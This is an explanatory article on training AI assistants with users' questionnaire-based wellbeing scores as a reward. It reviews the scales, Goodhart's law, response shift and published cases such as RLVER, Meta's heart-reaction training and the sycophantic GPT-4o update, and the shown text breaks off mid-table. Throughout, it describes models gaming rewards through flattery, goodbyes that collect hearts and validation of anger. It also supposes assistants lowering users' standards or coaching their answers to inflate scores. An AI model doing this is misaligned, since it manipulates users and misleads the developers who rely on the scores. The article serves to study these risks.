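# Risks of training AI assistants directly on user-reported wellbeing scores

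## What would it mean to train an assistant on wellbeing scores?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude with an automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside the program, making some kinds of reply more likely and others less. The developer's chosen measure of success determines which kinds become more likely. For everyday conversation, the usual measure is whether people like a reply when they read it. Developers could instead measure whether people's lives go better afterwards. The cheap way to find out is to ask them, using a short questionnaire like those doctors and survey statisticians have used for decades.

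A wellbeing score is a number calculated entirely from a user's own answers to a questionnaire about symptoms, mood or satisfaction with life. Training an assistant on these scores means collecting them from its users and adjusting the assistant towards whatever replies improve them. The idea has an obvious appeal, but it can go wrong in unusual ways because the person the assistant talks to also provides the measure of its success.

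### The questionnaires

A symptom scale is a fixed questionnaire that adds up how often a person has had the symptoms of a condition. A life-satisfaction rating is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, put as a number. Two common examples of each:

| Questionnaire | Subject | Questions | Total | Period covered | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression | 9, worth 0–3 each | 0–27 | Last two weeks | Lower |
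| GAD-7 | Anxiety | 7, worth 0–3 each | 0–21 | Last two weeks | Lower |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Life as a whole | 5, worth 1–7 each | 5–35 | None | Higher |
| Single life rating | Life as a whole | 1 | 0–10 | "These days" | Higher |

The PHQ-9 is the depression part of the Patient Health Questionnaire, which Robert Spitzer, Janet Williams, Kurt Kroenke and colleagues developed for busy doctors. A person reports how often each of nine problems has bothered them: little interest or pleasure in doing things, feeling down or hopeless, sleeping badly or too much, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, being noticeably slow or restless, and thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). According to the Joint Commission's *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire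 (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. In its worked example, a 43-year-old woman who has felt tired for a month has three answers that score 1, two that score 2 and three that score 3, for a total of 16, which is in the moderately severe range.

The score of 16 measures the severity of the woman's symptoms but is not a diagnosis. In the example, a physician diagnoses her only after questioning her and ruling out a history of mania, an illness or drug that would explain the symptoms, and ordinary bereavement. Her score would have been 16 even if one of these had been present. The nine questions also count equally, so a person's score can fall by the same amount whether they stop overeating or stop thinking about death.

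The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety. NHS Scotland's *GAD-7 Anxiety* lists the seven problems as nervousness, being unable to stop worrying, worrying about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and a fear that something awful might happen. Anxiety counts as mild from a score of 5, moderate from 10 and severe from 15.

Life-satisfaction questions do not ask about symptoms. The University of Connecticut's *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024) reproduces a questionnaire that Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. People mark how far they agree that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they lived it over. A total score of 20 is neutral, and anything above 30 is "extremely satisfied". According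 to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, the questionnaire sets no time frame and takes about a minute.

The single question in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, is even shorter: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The OECD chose "these days" to get a considered judgement, and it treats momentary mood as noise. For the same reason, it tells survey designers to put the question near the start, well away from anything that might stir strong feelings or affect how people interpret it.

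Therapists already use symptom scales week by week, a practice known as routine outcome monitoring. Patients of NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, fill in a depression measure and an anxiety measure at every session. Under NHS England's *Service standards*, the clinician and a supervisor review the answers, including those to individual questions, to see where a patient is stuck and plan what comes next. One reason for the practice is that therapists' own impressions tend to be too optimistic. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which clinicians identified 3 of 550 patients as likely to get worse, and 40 did. Showing clinicians the scores has a small average benefit, about 0.15 of a standard deviation on symptoms across 58 studies. But the clinician or the patient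 still considers why the score moved and decides whether the treatment should change, and no algorithm optimizes the score.

### How training turns a number into behaviour

An assistant is built around a language model, which writes by repeatedly drawing a word or piece of a word from a list of probabilities. Billions of internal numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, the reply receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that replies with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards less so. The algorithm repeats this many times, without any information about why a reply received its reward.

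For conversation, the figure has mostly come from human preferences. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise the method: raters compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. Since raters cannot read every trial reply, developers commonly train a second model to imitate their verdicts. This reward model gives any reply a number r, and developers fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts the raters' choice:

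P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two numbers are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A's number is higher by 2, the prediction is about 88%. Training then adjusts the assistant to maximise the average of r, the reward model's score, usually minus β times a measure of how far the assistant has drifted from its starting point. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to that starting point, which limits how far training can raise the reward.

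Preferences are a flawed source of reward because raters and users judge a reply before any of its consequences have arrived. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a pleasant answer each time, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation without ever lowering the assistant's reward. Clicks and time spent are worse measures, since people click on many things they would not defend afterwards. Amanda Ngo, writing as amandango, in *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, contrasts reading a book with bingeing on Netflix, and a company that learns only from behaviour will cater to the bingeing. Asking someone how they have been for the past two weeks seems clearly closer to measuring what matters. Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to offer an opt-in mode built for long-term wellbeing.

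### One user, from conversation to changed model

Suppose an invented user, Ruth, agrees to fill in the PHQ-9 when she signs up and scores 14. That evening she tells the assistant that she has been lying awake for days, since a quarrel with her sister, and has dropped her evening class. The assistant could reply in many ways, and it happens to suggest that she ring her sister on Sunday and go back to the class once before deciding about the rest of term.

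Two weeks later the app shows her the nine questions again, and this time her answers add up to 9. Lower is better on this scale, so the system subtracts the second total from the first and stores the result, 5, with the conversation. It does this for every user who answers, and some of the stored numbers are negative because those users' totals went up.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of a huge number of trial replies, and waiting a fortnight for each score is impractical. The developer therefore trains a reward model on the stored pairs to predict, from a conversation, how far the user's total will fall. The assistant writes trial replies to thousands of opening messages, the reward model rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights. The next person who writes in about a family quarrel gets a reply a little more like those that came before a falling score,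 though nobody has considered whether Ruth should have rung her sister.

The 5 also doesn't reflect only that one reply. Ruth had eleven other conversations with the assistant in those two weeks, her sister apologised, and a difficult colleague went on holiday. Matching a late result to the action that produced it is called the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues point out that it gets harder as the delay grows, because the feedback becomes sparse and noisy and training leans towards whatever signal is plentiful. If the assistant varies its replies at random across many users, the influence of unrelated events, such as the apology and the colleague's holiday, will roughly cancel out. The effects of the replies on the scores will remain, and these include changes in how people fill in the form as well as changes in their lives.

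### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Every wellbeing score is one. A crude way to write this down is

S = W + E

where S is the score, W is the part that reflects how the person is really doing, and E is everything else that moves the answers, such as the weather that morning, a wish to seem well, or the way someone happens to read a question. In an ordinary survey E is mostly a nuisance that averages away. A training algorithm that maximises S has no reason to prefer a gain in W to a gain in E, and will take whichever is easier to produce.

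In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more commonly quoted version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are called Goodhart's law. The law describes a tendency and gives no figure for how much pressure a given measure can take, so training on a wellbeing score might do real good for a while before the score stopped being a useful measure of wellbeing.

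Health services also face this problem. NHS Talking Therapies has a target that, of the people who go on to have a course of treatment, 75% should have their first session within six weeks of referral and 95% within eighteen. The first session is mainly an assessment, so a service can see people early and then put them on an internal waiting list. Its headline figure improves while its patients wait as long as before. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018) lists this among the changes that services should avoid, along with capping the number of sessions and turning towards milder cases. To guard against hidden waits, NHS England also publishes the wait between the first and second sessions. Managers with a target and a tight budget can find such arrangements without intending to cheat, by trying things and keeping what works, much as reinforcement learning does.

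Symptom scales have similar gaps. NHS England notes that the GAD-7 has no question about avoiding situations, which is the central feature of agoraphobia and of much social anxiety. Someone who gives up going out may well feel and report less nervousness for a fortnight. A reward computed from the seven answers would then go up, although a therapist would notice that the patient had cancelled everything. The PHQ-9 has a good record of detecting change when patients receive treatment, but that record comes from clinics, where nobody was searching through millions of possible sentences for the ones that lower the total.

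### Reward, audit measure, alarm

Whether any of this matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose Ruth's second total had been 19, five points worse than her first.

If the score is used as a reward, the 19 becomes a reward of −5, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that replies like the ones she received become rarer for everybody. Training puts more pressure on a score than any other use, because it tries out replies on an enormous scale and keeps moving towards whatever the reward favours, for good reasons or bad.

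An audit measure is a score that people use to judge a model but never to train it. Ruth's 19 would go into an average for everyone who used the new version of the assistant. Perhaps a few times a year, staff or an outside inspector would compare the new version's average with the old one's and decide whether to release the new version, hold it back or look into what went wrong. Ngo's dashboard, which collects users' ratings of their conversations and ranks AI products in public, is close to this. So are the published results of NHS Talking Therapies, which expects about half of the people it treats to recover reliably, meaning that their score moves from above a clinical cut-off to below it and changes by more than the scale's measurement error. Some pressure remains, because a company that builds twenty versions and always ships the one with the best average is still selecting on the score,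 though slowly and with people in a position to ask questions. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an article in The Gradient by Joel Lehman and Ngo, takes roughly this position. It argues that many imperfect wellbeing measures should guide development but that none should be a direct target of optimisation.

An alarm is a rule that calls for a check on any user whose answers cross a threshold. Ruth's 19 counts on its own, whatever the average is. The Joint Commission treats a PHQ-9 total of 10 as a "yellow flag" and 15 as a "red flag", the level at which active treatment is probably warranted, and leaves the final judgement of self-harm risk to a clinical interview. So somebody gets in touch with Ruth to find out what is going on. The alarm leaves the assistant's weights unchanged and puts no pressure on the score, unless the company trains the assistant to set off fewer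 alarms and so turns the alarm into a reward.

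## Has anyone trained a model this way?

No developer has publicly reported training a language model on its users' answers to the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 or any other symptom scale. Companies publish little about their rewards, so one of them may have done it without saying so. The research on counselling models, companion chatbots and adaptive health apps contains only partial examples, and Anderson and colleagues were still calling for such a model in August 2026. Some of these examples trained a weak algorithm on real people's mood ratings, and others trained a strong one on simulated users. Strong algorithms that were trained on real users learned from heart and thumb reactions rather than from a questionnaire.

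### A daily mood rating from real people

The closest case among health apps is StayWell, a 60-day programme of supportive text messages. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales et al., 2025) reports a test of it on 1,121 adults in the United States. Every day, participants answered the question "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?", and the system used their answer as the reward.

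The researchers prepared all 192 messages, in six categories such as planning pleasant activities or tolerating distress. Each morning the algorithm picked a category and a time of day, or sent nothing, which gave it about twenty options. It used a separate statistical model for each participant to predict the next mood rating from the day of the week, the past week's average mood and the recent messages. It then looked for the option with the highest predicted rating. A second group received messages at random, and a third received only the mood question.

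Participants also filled in the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about self-harm, at the start and end of the trial. The algorithm used neither score, so both scales served as audit measures. Depression scores fell by 3.1 points with the algorithm, 2.5 with random messages and 2.7 with the mood question alone, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The difference in anxiety scores was slightly larger and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with mild depression did 1.2 points better with the algorithm than with random messages, but the researchers found this only when they searched through subgroups afterwards.

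One likely reason for the weak result is that the algorithm had little data to learn from. People in its group answered 74% of the mood questions, or about 44 each, which gave it roughly two ratings per person for every option. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues also don't compare the daily ratings between groups, so it isn't clear that the algorithm raised even its own reward. It was also very unlikely to find a way to exploit the question, because it had so few ratings and could only choose among prewritten messages.

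Other adaptive apps record users' feelings without using them as a reward. *Responsible data selection method for algorithmic personalization of health apps* (de Groot, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,181 adolescents whose app set them daily coping exercises. In the simulations, the algorithm could consider a teenager's emotions when choosing an exercise, but its goal was to get varied exercises completed. Such an algorithm can learn which exercise a sad teenager is likely to finish, but it isn't rewarded for making the teenager less sad.

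### Questionnaires that nobody filled in

A few researchers have used established psychological questionnaires but had software supply the answers. In *SupervisorBot*, Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2022) built a system that suggests treatment strategies to a therapist during a session. It turns each sentence the patient speaks into a list of numbers, does the same with the items of a questionnaire about the working alliance between patient and therapist, and uses the similarity between the two as the reward. The patient never answers the questionnaire, and a patient who talks warmly about the therapist while getting worse would still produce a high reward.

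*Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025) evaluated a counselling model using estimated scores on the PANAS, a standard questionnaire about positive and negative feelings. After each session between the counselling model and a simulated client, a language model estimated how such a client would probably score.

In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained a small model on dialogue from the television drama *In Treatment*, without using patient reports. They rewarded each reply for fluency, relevance, empathy and suitable emotion, which are qualities of sounding like a good therapist, regardless of how the reply would affect a patient.

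### Tencent's simulated friend

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, is the most direct published attempt to train a language model to make someone feel better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to talk to a person with a troubled story, played by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.

For each conversation, the simulator receives a character's personality, a detailed account of what has gone wrong, and a hidden intention that it must not reveal. The 500 training scenarios use eight different intentions. Some characters want practical advice or a critical analysis of the problem. In 66 scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree, and in 57, the character wants sincere praise for what they did.

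The model's instructions describe the character as a friend, and the goal as improving the friend's mood or making the relationship closer. After every reply, the simulator works through what the reply was trying to convey, whether it suits the hidden intention and how this character would take it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by as much as 10 points. The conversation stops early if the score reaches either end. Otherwise it runs for a fixed number of turns, and the reward for the whole conversation is

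r = e / 100

where e is the score after the last reply. Suppose a character whose manager took credit for her work stands at 50. A brisk suggestion to complain to the personnel department drops her to 44, two sympathetic replies bring her up to 60, and the conversation earns 0.6.

The score measures the character's emotion, which the simulator's instructions define as a blend of feeling and participation, meaning how much the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. A character can reach 100 and say goodbye happily while the manager is still taking the credit, because nothing in the simulation measures whether the character's life improved.

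The training worked very well on its own measure, the Sentient Benchmark, which averages the final emotion scores. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's math performance barely declined. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, and the 100 test scenarios drew on the same eight hidden intentions. A model could therefore score just as well by learning what DeepSeek-V3 prefers as by learning to comfort people.

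The changes in behaviour fit both readings. Praise and deep empathy became much more common over training, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues take this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy. They also point out that the replies did not simply get longer, and indiscriminate flattery would not have won every conversation because some characters wanted criticism or advice. The choice of simulator clearly mattered. Training against a more reserved character, which responded well to 33% of supportive moves instead of 52%, produced a model that scored only 66.4 on the same benchmark.

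### The successors and a retest

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by another group (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested RLVER with other language models as judges. It compared the original Qwen model with the RLVER-trained one on the Sentient Benchmark and two other tests of emotional skill. Each cell shows the score before training, then the score after it.

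| Judge | Sentient Benchmark | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

The improvement on the home benchmark remains under a different judge, but it is much smaller. On the other two tests it mostly disappears. Some caution is warranted because Huang and colleagues want their own method to beat RLVER, which is their baseline, but the pattern holds under all three judges with one exception.

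Other successors have changed the reward without bringing in real users. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, object that one score at the end of a conversation cannot identify the replies that helped. In their version, a judge keeps three numbers for what the simulated user still needs: to feel understood, to feel comforted and to feel able to act. The distance from having no unmet needs is

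d = √(x² + y² + z²)

and each reply earns the distance before it minus the distance after it. If the needs stand at 3, 4 and 0, the distance is 5. A reply that removes the second need leaves a distance of 3 and earns 2. The method also credits a reply with progress that comes later in the conversation, a small version of the long horizon that a wellbeing score would require. The larger Qwen3-32B gained 15 points this way on EMPA, the benchmark that supplied the training environment, and less than 2 on EQ-Bench.

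*When Clients Stop Following*, a counselling project from June 2026, rewards a model for both the client's mood and progress through counselling. The model gains up to 1 point when a simulated client's emotion rises and loses up to 1 when it falls. Moving to the next stage of counselling earns 0.5, or 2.5 if the client's emotion is already above 70. This strongly favours cheering clients up before working on anything difficult. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) applies a simpler rule to a system that carries out tasks for its users. A reply scores 1 if the simulated user's next emotion is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative, and that score is compared with what other possible replies would have produced.

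Some of this work does use human judgement. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion model on two learned rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding human, and had human annotators check the examples behind the empathy reward. Huang's group used 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared to train a model to write a new marking scheme for every turn. With these schemes as the reward, the Qwen model scored 55.9 on EQBench3 under the DeepSeek judge, against 44.2 for RLVER, so a better reward did generalise better. However, the people comparing replies were annotators, and nobody asked them about their own wellbeing.

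### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can react to a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on one for safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public.

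| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and started saying goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version signed off every time. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the data. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The algorithm could not distinguish the good conversation, which had earned the heart, from the "bye" that happened to accompany it.

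Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them optimised for hearts, the predicted heart rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. The versions trained on it did collect more hearts, as predicted, but the connection between a heart and a good reply weakened. In the earlier equation, S rose, and a noticeable part of the rise came from E. A company that looked only at hearts would have counted the 28% version as its best.

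The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which are also the conversations where a wellbeing score would matter most. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the heart reward did little to keep the assistant truthful.

### Thumbs at OpenAI

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with and praising people when the facts did not justify it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions.

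The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not isolate how much the ratings contributed. Other possible causes include the way the model used its memory of past conversations.

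The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B tests, where a small share of users try the new model and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern, and it released the update because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

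The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they measured much the same thing. If training makes a model better at getting thumbs-up ratings, a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement. The testers' unease was the only evidence from another source, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of such concerns, even when the numbers look good.

### Ash, and training on predicted answers

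Ash, a therapy app from Slingshot AI, may be trained on wellbeing scores, but the company says only that the app learns from immediate and longer-term signals in its conversations. The longer-term signals could include symptom scores, but they could equally be whether users come back or mention having done what they planned. Even if a study measured Ash users' symptom scores, that would not show that Slingshot trained the app on them.

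Using predicted survey answers, at least, is well established. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) trained a simple statistical model to predict the score a user would give a conversation, and used the predictions as a reward. Recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a platform, do something similar on a vast scale. YouTube said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, trains a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would answer, and uses the predictions in its recommendations. It counts viewing time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five stars.

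YouTube adopted the surveys because viewing time alone had proved a bad guide to what people were glad to have watched, which is close to the argument for asking Ruth about her fortnight. The same method could be applied to her PHQ-9 total. But a viewer rates one video shortly after watching it, so the star rating doesn't measure how their evening went, let alone their month.

### How far a heart is from a PHQ-9

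A user can leave a heart reaction in a second, and it applies to a single message, whereas a PHQ-9 total covers two weeks of symptoms. A cheerful goodbye won't help Ruth sleep. This is a fair reason to think that a symptom scale would be harder to game than any signal Meta or OpenAI used, and the model's habit of saying "bye" shouldn't be used to predict what would happen to her score.

The same distance makes a symptom scale harder to learn from. StayWell collected a rating nearly every day, and its algorithm still achieved little. A developer with only one total score every two weeks would depend even more on a reward model's predictions. Meta's reward model learned the link between "bye" and hearts at this stage, from accurate data about real people.

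These cases give good reason to expect that training could raise a wellbeing score, and that some of the rise would come from features of the scoring. They don't show how large that part would be. Measuring it would take a trial with a capable language model, real users and answers that arrive weeks later, and nobody has published one.

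## Can an assistant raise the score without improving the user's life?

A wellbeing score depends on how a person is doing and also on how that person turns the answer into a number. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls this conversion the reporting function. Someone considers how they feel, then decides where a feeling with no natural upper limit belongs on a scale that stops at 10. In symbols,

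S = f(w)

where w is the person's actual state and f is their reporting function. Part of E in the earlier equation, S = W + E, is a habit of judgement, such as whom the person compares themselves with, and an assistant could shift that habit in the same direction for thousands of users at once. The shift would not average away as the weather does.

The difference between two scores from the same person measures a change in their wellbeing (w) only if the way they turn wellbeing into a score (f) has stayed the same. Statisticians usually assume that it has. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) questioned that assumption by interviewing people at length about how they arrive at their score.

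An assistant that really helps changes the user's situation. With its help, Ruth, the invented user who had quarrelled with her sister, rings her sister, they make up, and Ruth sleeps. If the assistant instead tells Ruth that most adult sisters barely speak, her situation stays the same but now seems rather good by comparison. Hospital patients make similar comparisons without prompting. *Response shifting*, a 2026 review of 14 interview studies, links changed standards to comparisons with people in poorer health.

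*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2024) distinguishes two ways that lower standards can raise a wellbeing score. A person's happiness may depend on a benchmark, so that lowering it makes them feel better. Or they may feel the same as before but use the numbers on the scale differently. Ruth would give the same answers on her form in both cases.

The assistant could also change her priorities, so that she gives the quarrel little weight when she judges her life. Or it could change how she interprets the question. She might at first take "life as a whole" to mean what she has achieved, then, after many conversations about gratitude, take it to mean whether she has things to be thankful for.

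Ruth's score can improve without any change in her outlook. She may like the assistant, suspect that her answers reflect on it, and report feeling better than she does to please it. The assistant might also coach her on particular items, by remarking the day before the form appears that one or two bad nights hardly count. More subtly, it might spend the whole fortnight on sleep, appetite and tiredness, because simple advice can improve her answers to those three questions, and ignore her hopelessness. This would help her, but less than the fall in her total suggests.

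### Three users who go from 5 to 7

Suppose that three invented users, Amara, Ben and Carla, judge their lives by their work and their friendships. On a fixed scale that only an all-knowing observer could apply, each has work worth 3 and friendships worth 7. Each gives a life rating of

S = p × work + (1 − p) × friendships + c

where p is the weight the person puts on work and c is how leniently they mark.

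| User | Work | Friendships | Weight on work (p) | Leniency (c) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before | 3 | 7 | ½ | 0 | 5 |
| Amara, after | 7 | 7 | ½ | 0 | 7 |
| Ben, after | 3 | 7 | ½ | +2 | 7 |
| Carla, after | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Amara, Ben and Carla each raised their reported wellbeing from 5 to 7, and the developer's database records the same reward of +2 for all three. Amara found a better job. Ben's job is still dull and he feels no happier doing it, but he now compares himself with an unemployed cousin. Carla has decided that work doesn't matter.

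Training would then favour the kind of conversation that most often produces such entries. Suppose job-hunting advice gets one user in ten a better job before the next survey, while talk about less fortunate people lowers the standards of four in ten. If either change adds 2 points to a user's score, the job-hunting conversations raise scores by 0.2 points on average and the others by 0.8. These proportions are made up, but a new job is less likely to arrive before the next survey, because hiring takes months and a person can find a new comparison in an evening.

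A randomised trial would not show whether the assistant had improved users' lives or only their scores. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) sets out conditions under which random assignment helps when people use a scale differently, because it spreads generous and harsh raters across both groups. But if the assistant itself made users rate more generously, their higher scores would look like a benefit.

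### Response shift

Health researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name response shift, which dates from 1979. It means a change in a person's answers caused by a change in their standards, priorities or understanding of the question. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard attributed the ratings to a change in their internal standard for dogmatism. An assistant trained on those ratings would have learned to avoid what the programme did.

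In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, and most later work starts from their definition. They described three sources of it. Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard. Someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after the worse pain of a kidney stone. Reprioritisation is a change in what matters to the person, as when someone disabled in a car crash comes to care more about relationships than about physical ability. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the person takes the question to cover. After a depression, for instance, someone may start to count exhaustion as part of their mental health.

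Vanier and colleagues later defined response shift as a change in scores beyond what a change in the thing measured can explain. Under this definition, a new standard is one possible cause of response shift rather than the shift itself. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, added that the cause must be a change of meaning. This excludes score changes that come from wanting to make a good impression or to justify effort already put in. Ben's two extra points are therefore a response shift, but a developer who corrected perfectly for response shift would still reward points that users added to please the assistant.

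Response shift is common but usually modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, found it in 130 of 150 studies, but in only 16% of the 4,868 effects those studies tested. Recalibration typically moved scores by 0.2 to 0.3 of a standard deviation, and the other kinds of response shift rarely moved them by more than 0.15. A recalibration of that size is small compared with the effect of a successful course of therapy, but large compared with the average gain of 0.15 from showing clinicians their patients' scores. An assistant's true effect on its users may well be closer to 0.15.

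Changes in how people interpret a rating scale can also hide improvement. Prati and Senik argue that people keep reinterpreting life-evaluation scales as the world around them changes. After correcting for this, they find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the raw ratings barely changed.

### Trying to detect it

The usual check for recalibration is the then-test. After treatment, patients rate how they are now and re-rate how they were before it, on the assumption that they will use the same standard for both answers. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. His improvement shrinks from 3 points to 1, and the 2-point difference between his two ratings of the earlier pain is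 the estimate of recalibration.

A then-test, in which people rate their earlier state again in retrospect, works only if they remember that state accurately and apply one standard. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering seven questions before radiotherapy, after it, and in a then-test. They compared the reasoning behind each pair of answers, such as the meaning given to the question and the standard of comparison. The reasoning differed in 382 of 701 comparisons between the original answers and those given after treatment. It differed in 401 comparisons between the answers given after treatment and the then-test answers from the same session. Of 162 then-test answers, 60 matched the originals in both the period considered and the description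 of it. One 78-year-old man, asked to recall his social life just before radiotherapy, described the time before his cancer diagnosis.

*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a 2026 study of knee-ligament surgery, states that no valid method yet separates recalibration from faulty memory. Vanier and colleagues note that people who expect to have improved tend to remember their earlier state as worse than it was. If a developer computed the reward using the then-test, which asks people to rate their earlier state from memory, an assistant could increase the reward by convincing users that they had been doing terribly before they started using it.

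Other methods check whether answers to some questions have shifted relative to the rest of the scale. The results for the PHQ-9 and its eight-question version are mixed. *Factor structure and measurement invariance across various demographic groups and over time*, a Spanish study of people in treatment for emotional disorders, found that the PHQ-9 measured the same thing at the start and three months later, and it attributes the large improvement to a real fall in depression. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* found that scores were comparable from 2 months to 12 months but not fully comparable with the baseline, which a reward would use to calculate improvement. If an assistant made people equally more lenient about all nine problems, these methods would miss the shift and it would look like recovery. They also can't check a single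 life rating, because there are no other questions to compare it with. Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing quantitative method can show unequivocally that the meaning of an answer has changed.

### When the person who gives the reward can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in general mathematical form. The standard model of a program that acts over time has a set of situations s, a set of actions a, rules for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function R. The paper adds θ, the person's cognitive state, meaning whatever affects their evaluations, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as s. For a wellbeing score, the reporting function f is part of θ.

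A model has an influence incentive when it can earn more reward by changing the person who scores it. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the incentive exists if every strategy that earns the maximum reward makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the assistant had done nothing. The model doesn't have to intend this or represent the person's mind.

In their main example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. After one exposure, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system collects Bob's evaluation at every step, exposing him at all H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10H.

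| Steps counted (H) | Always expose | Always leave alone |
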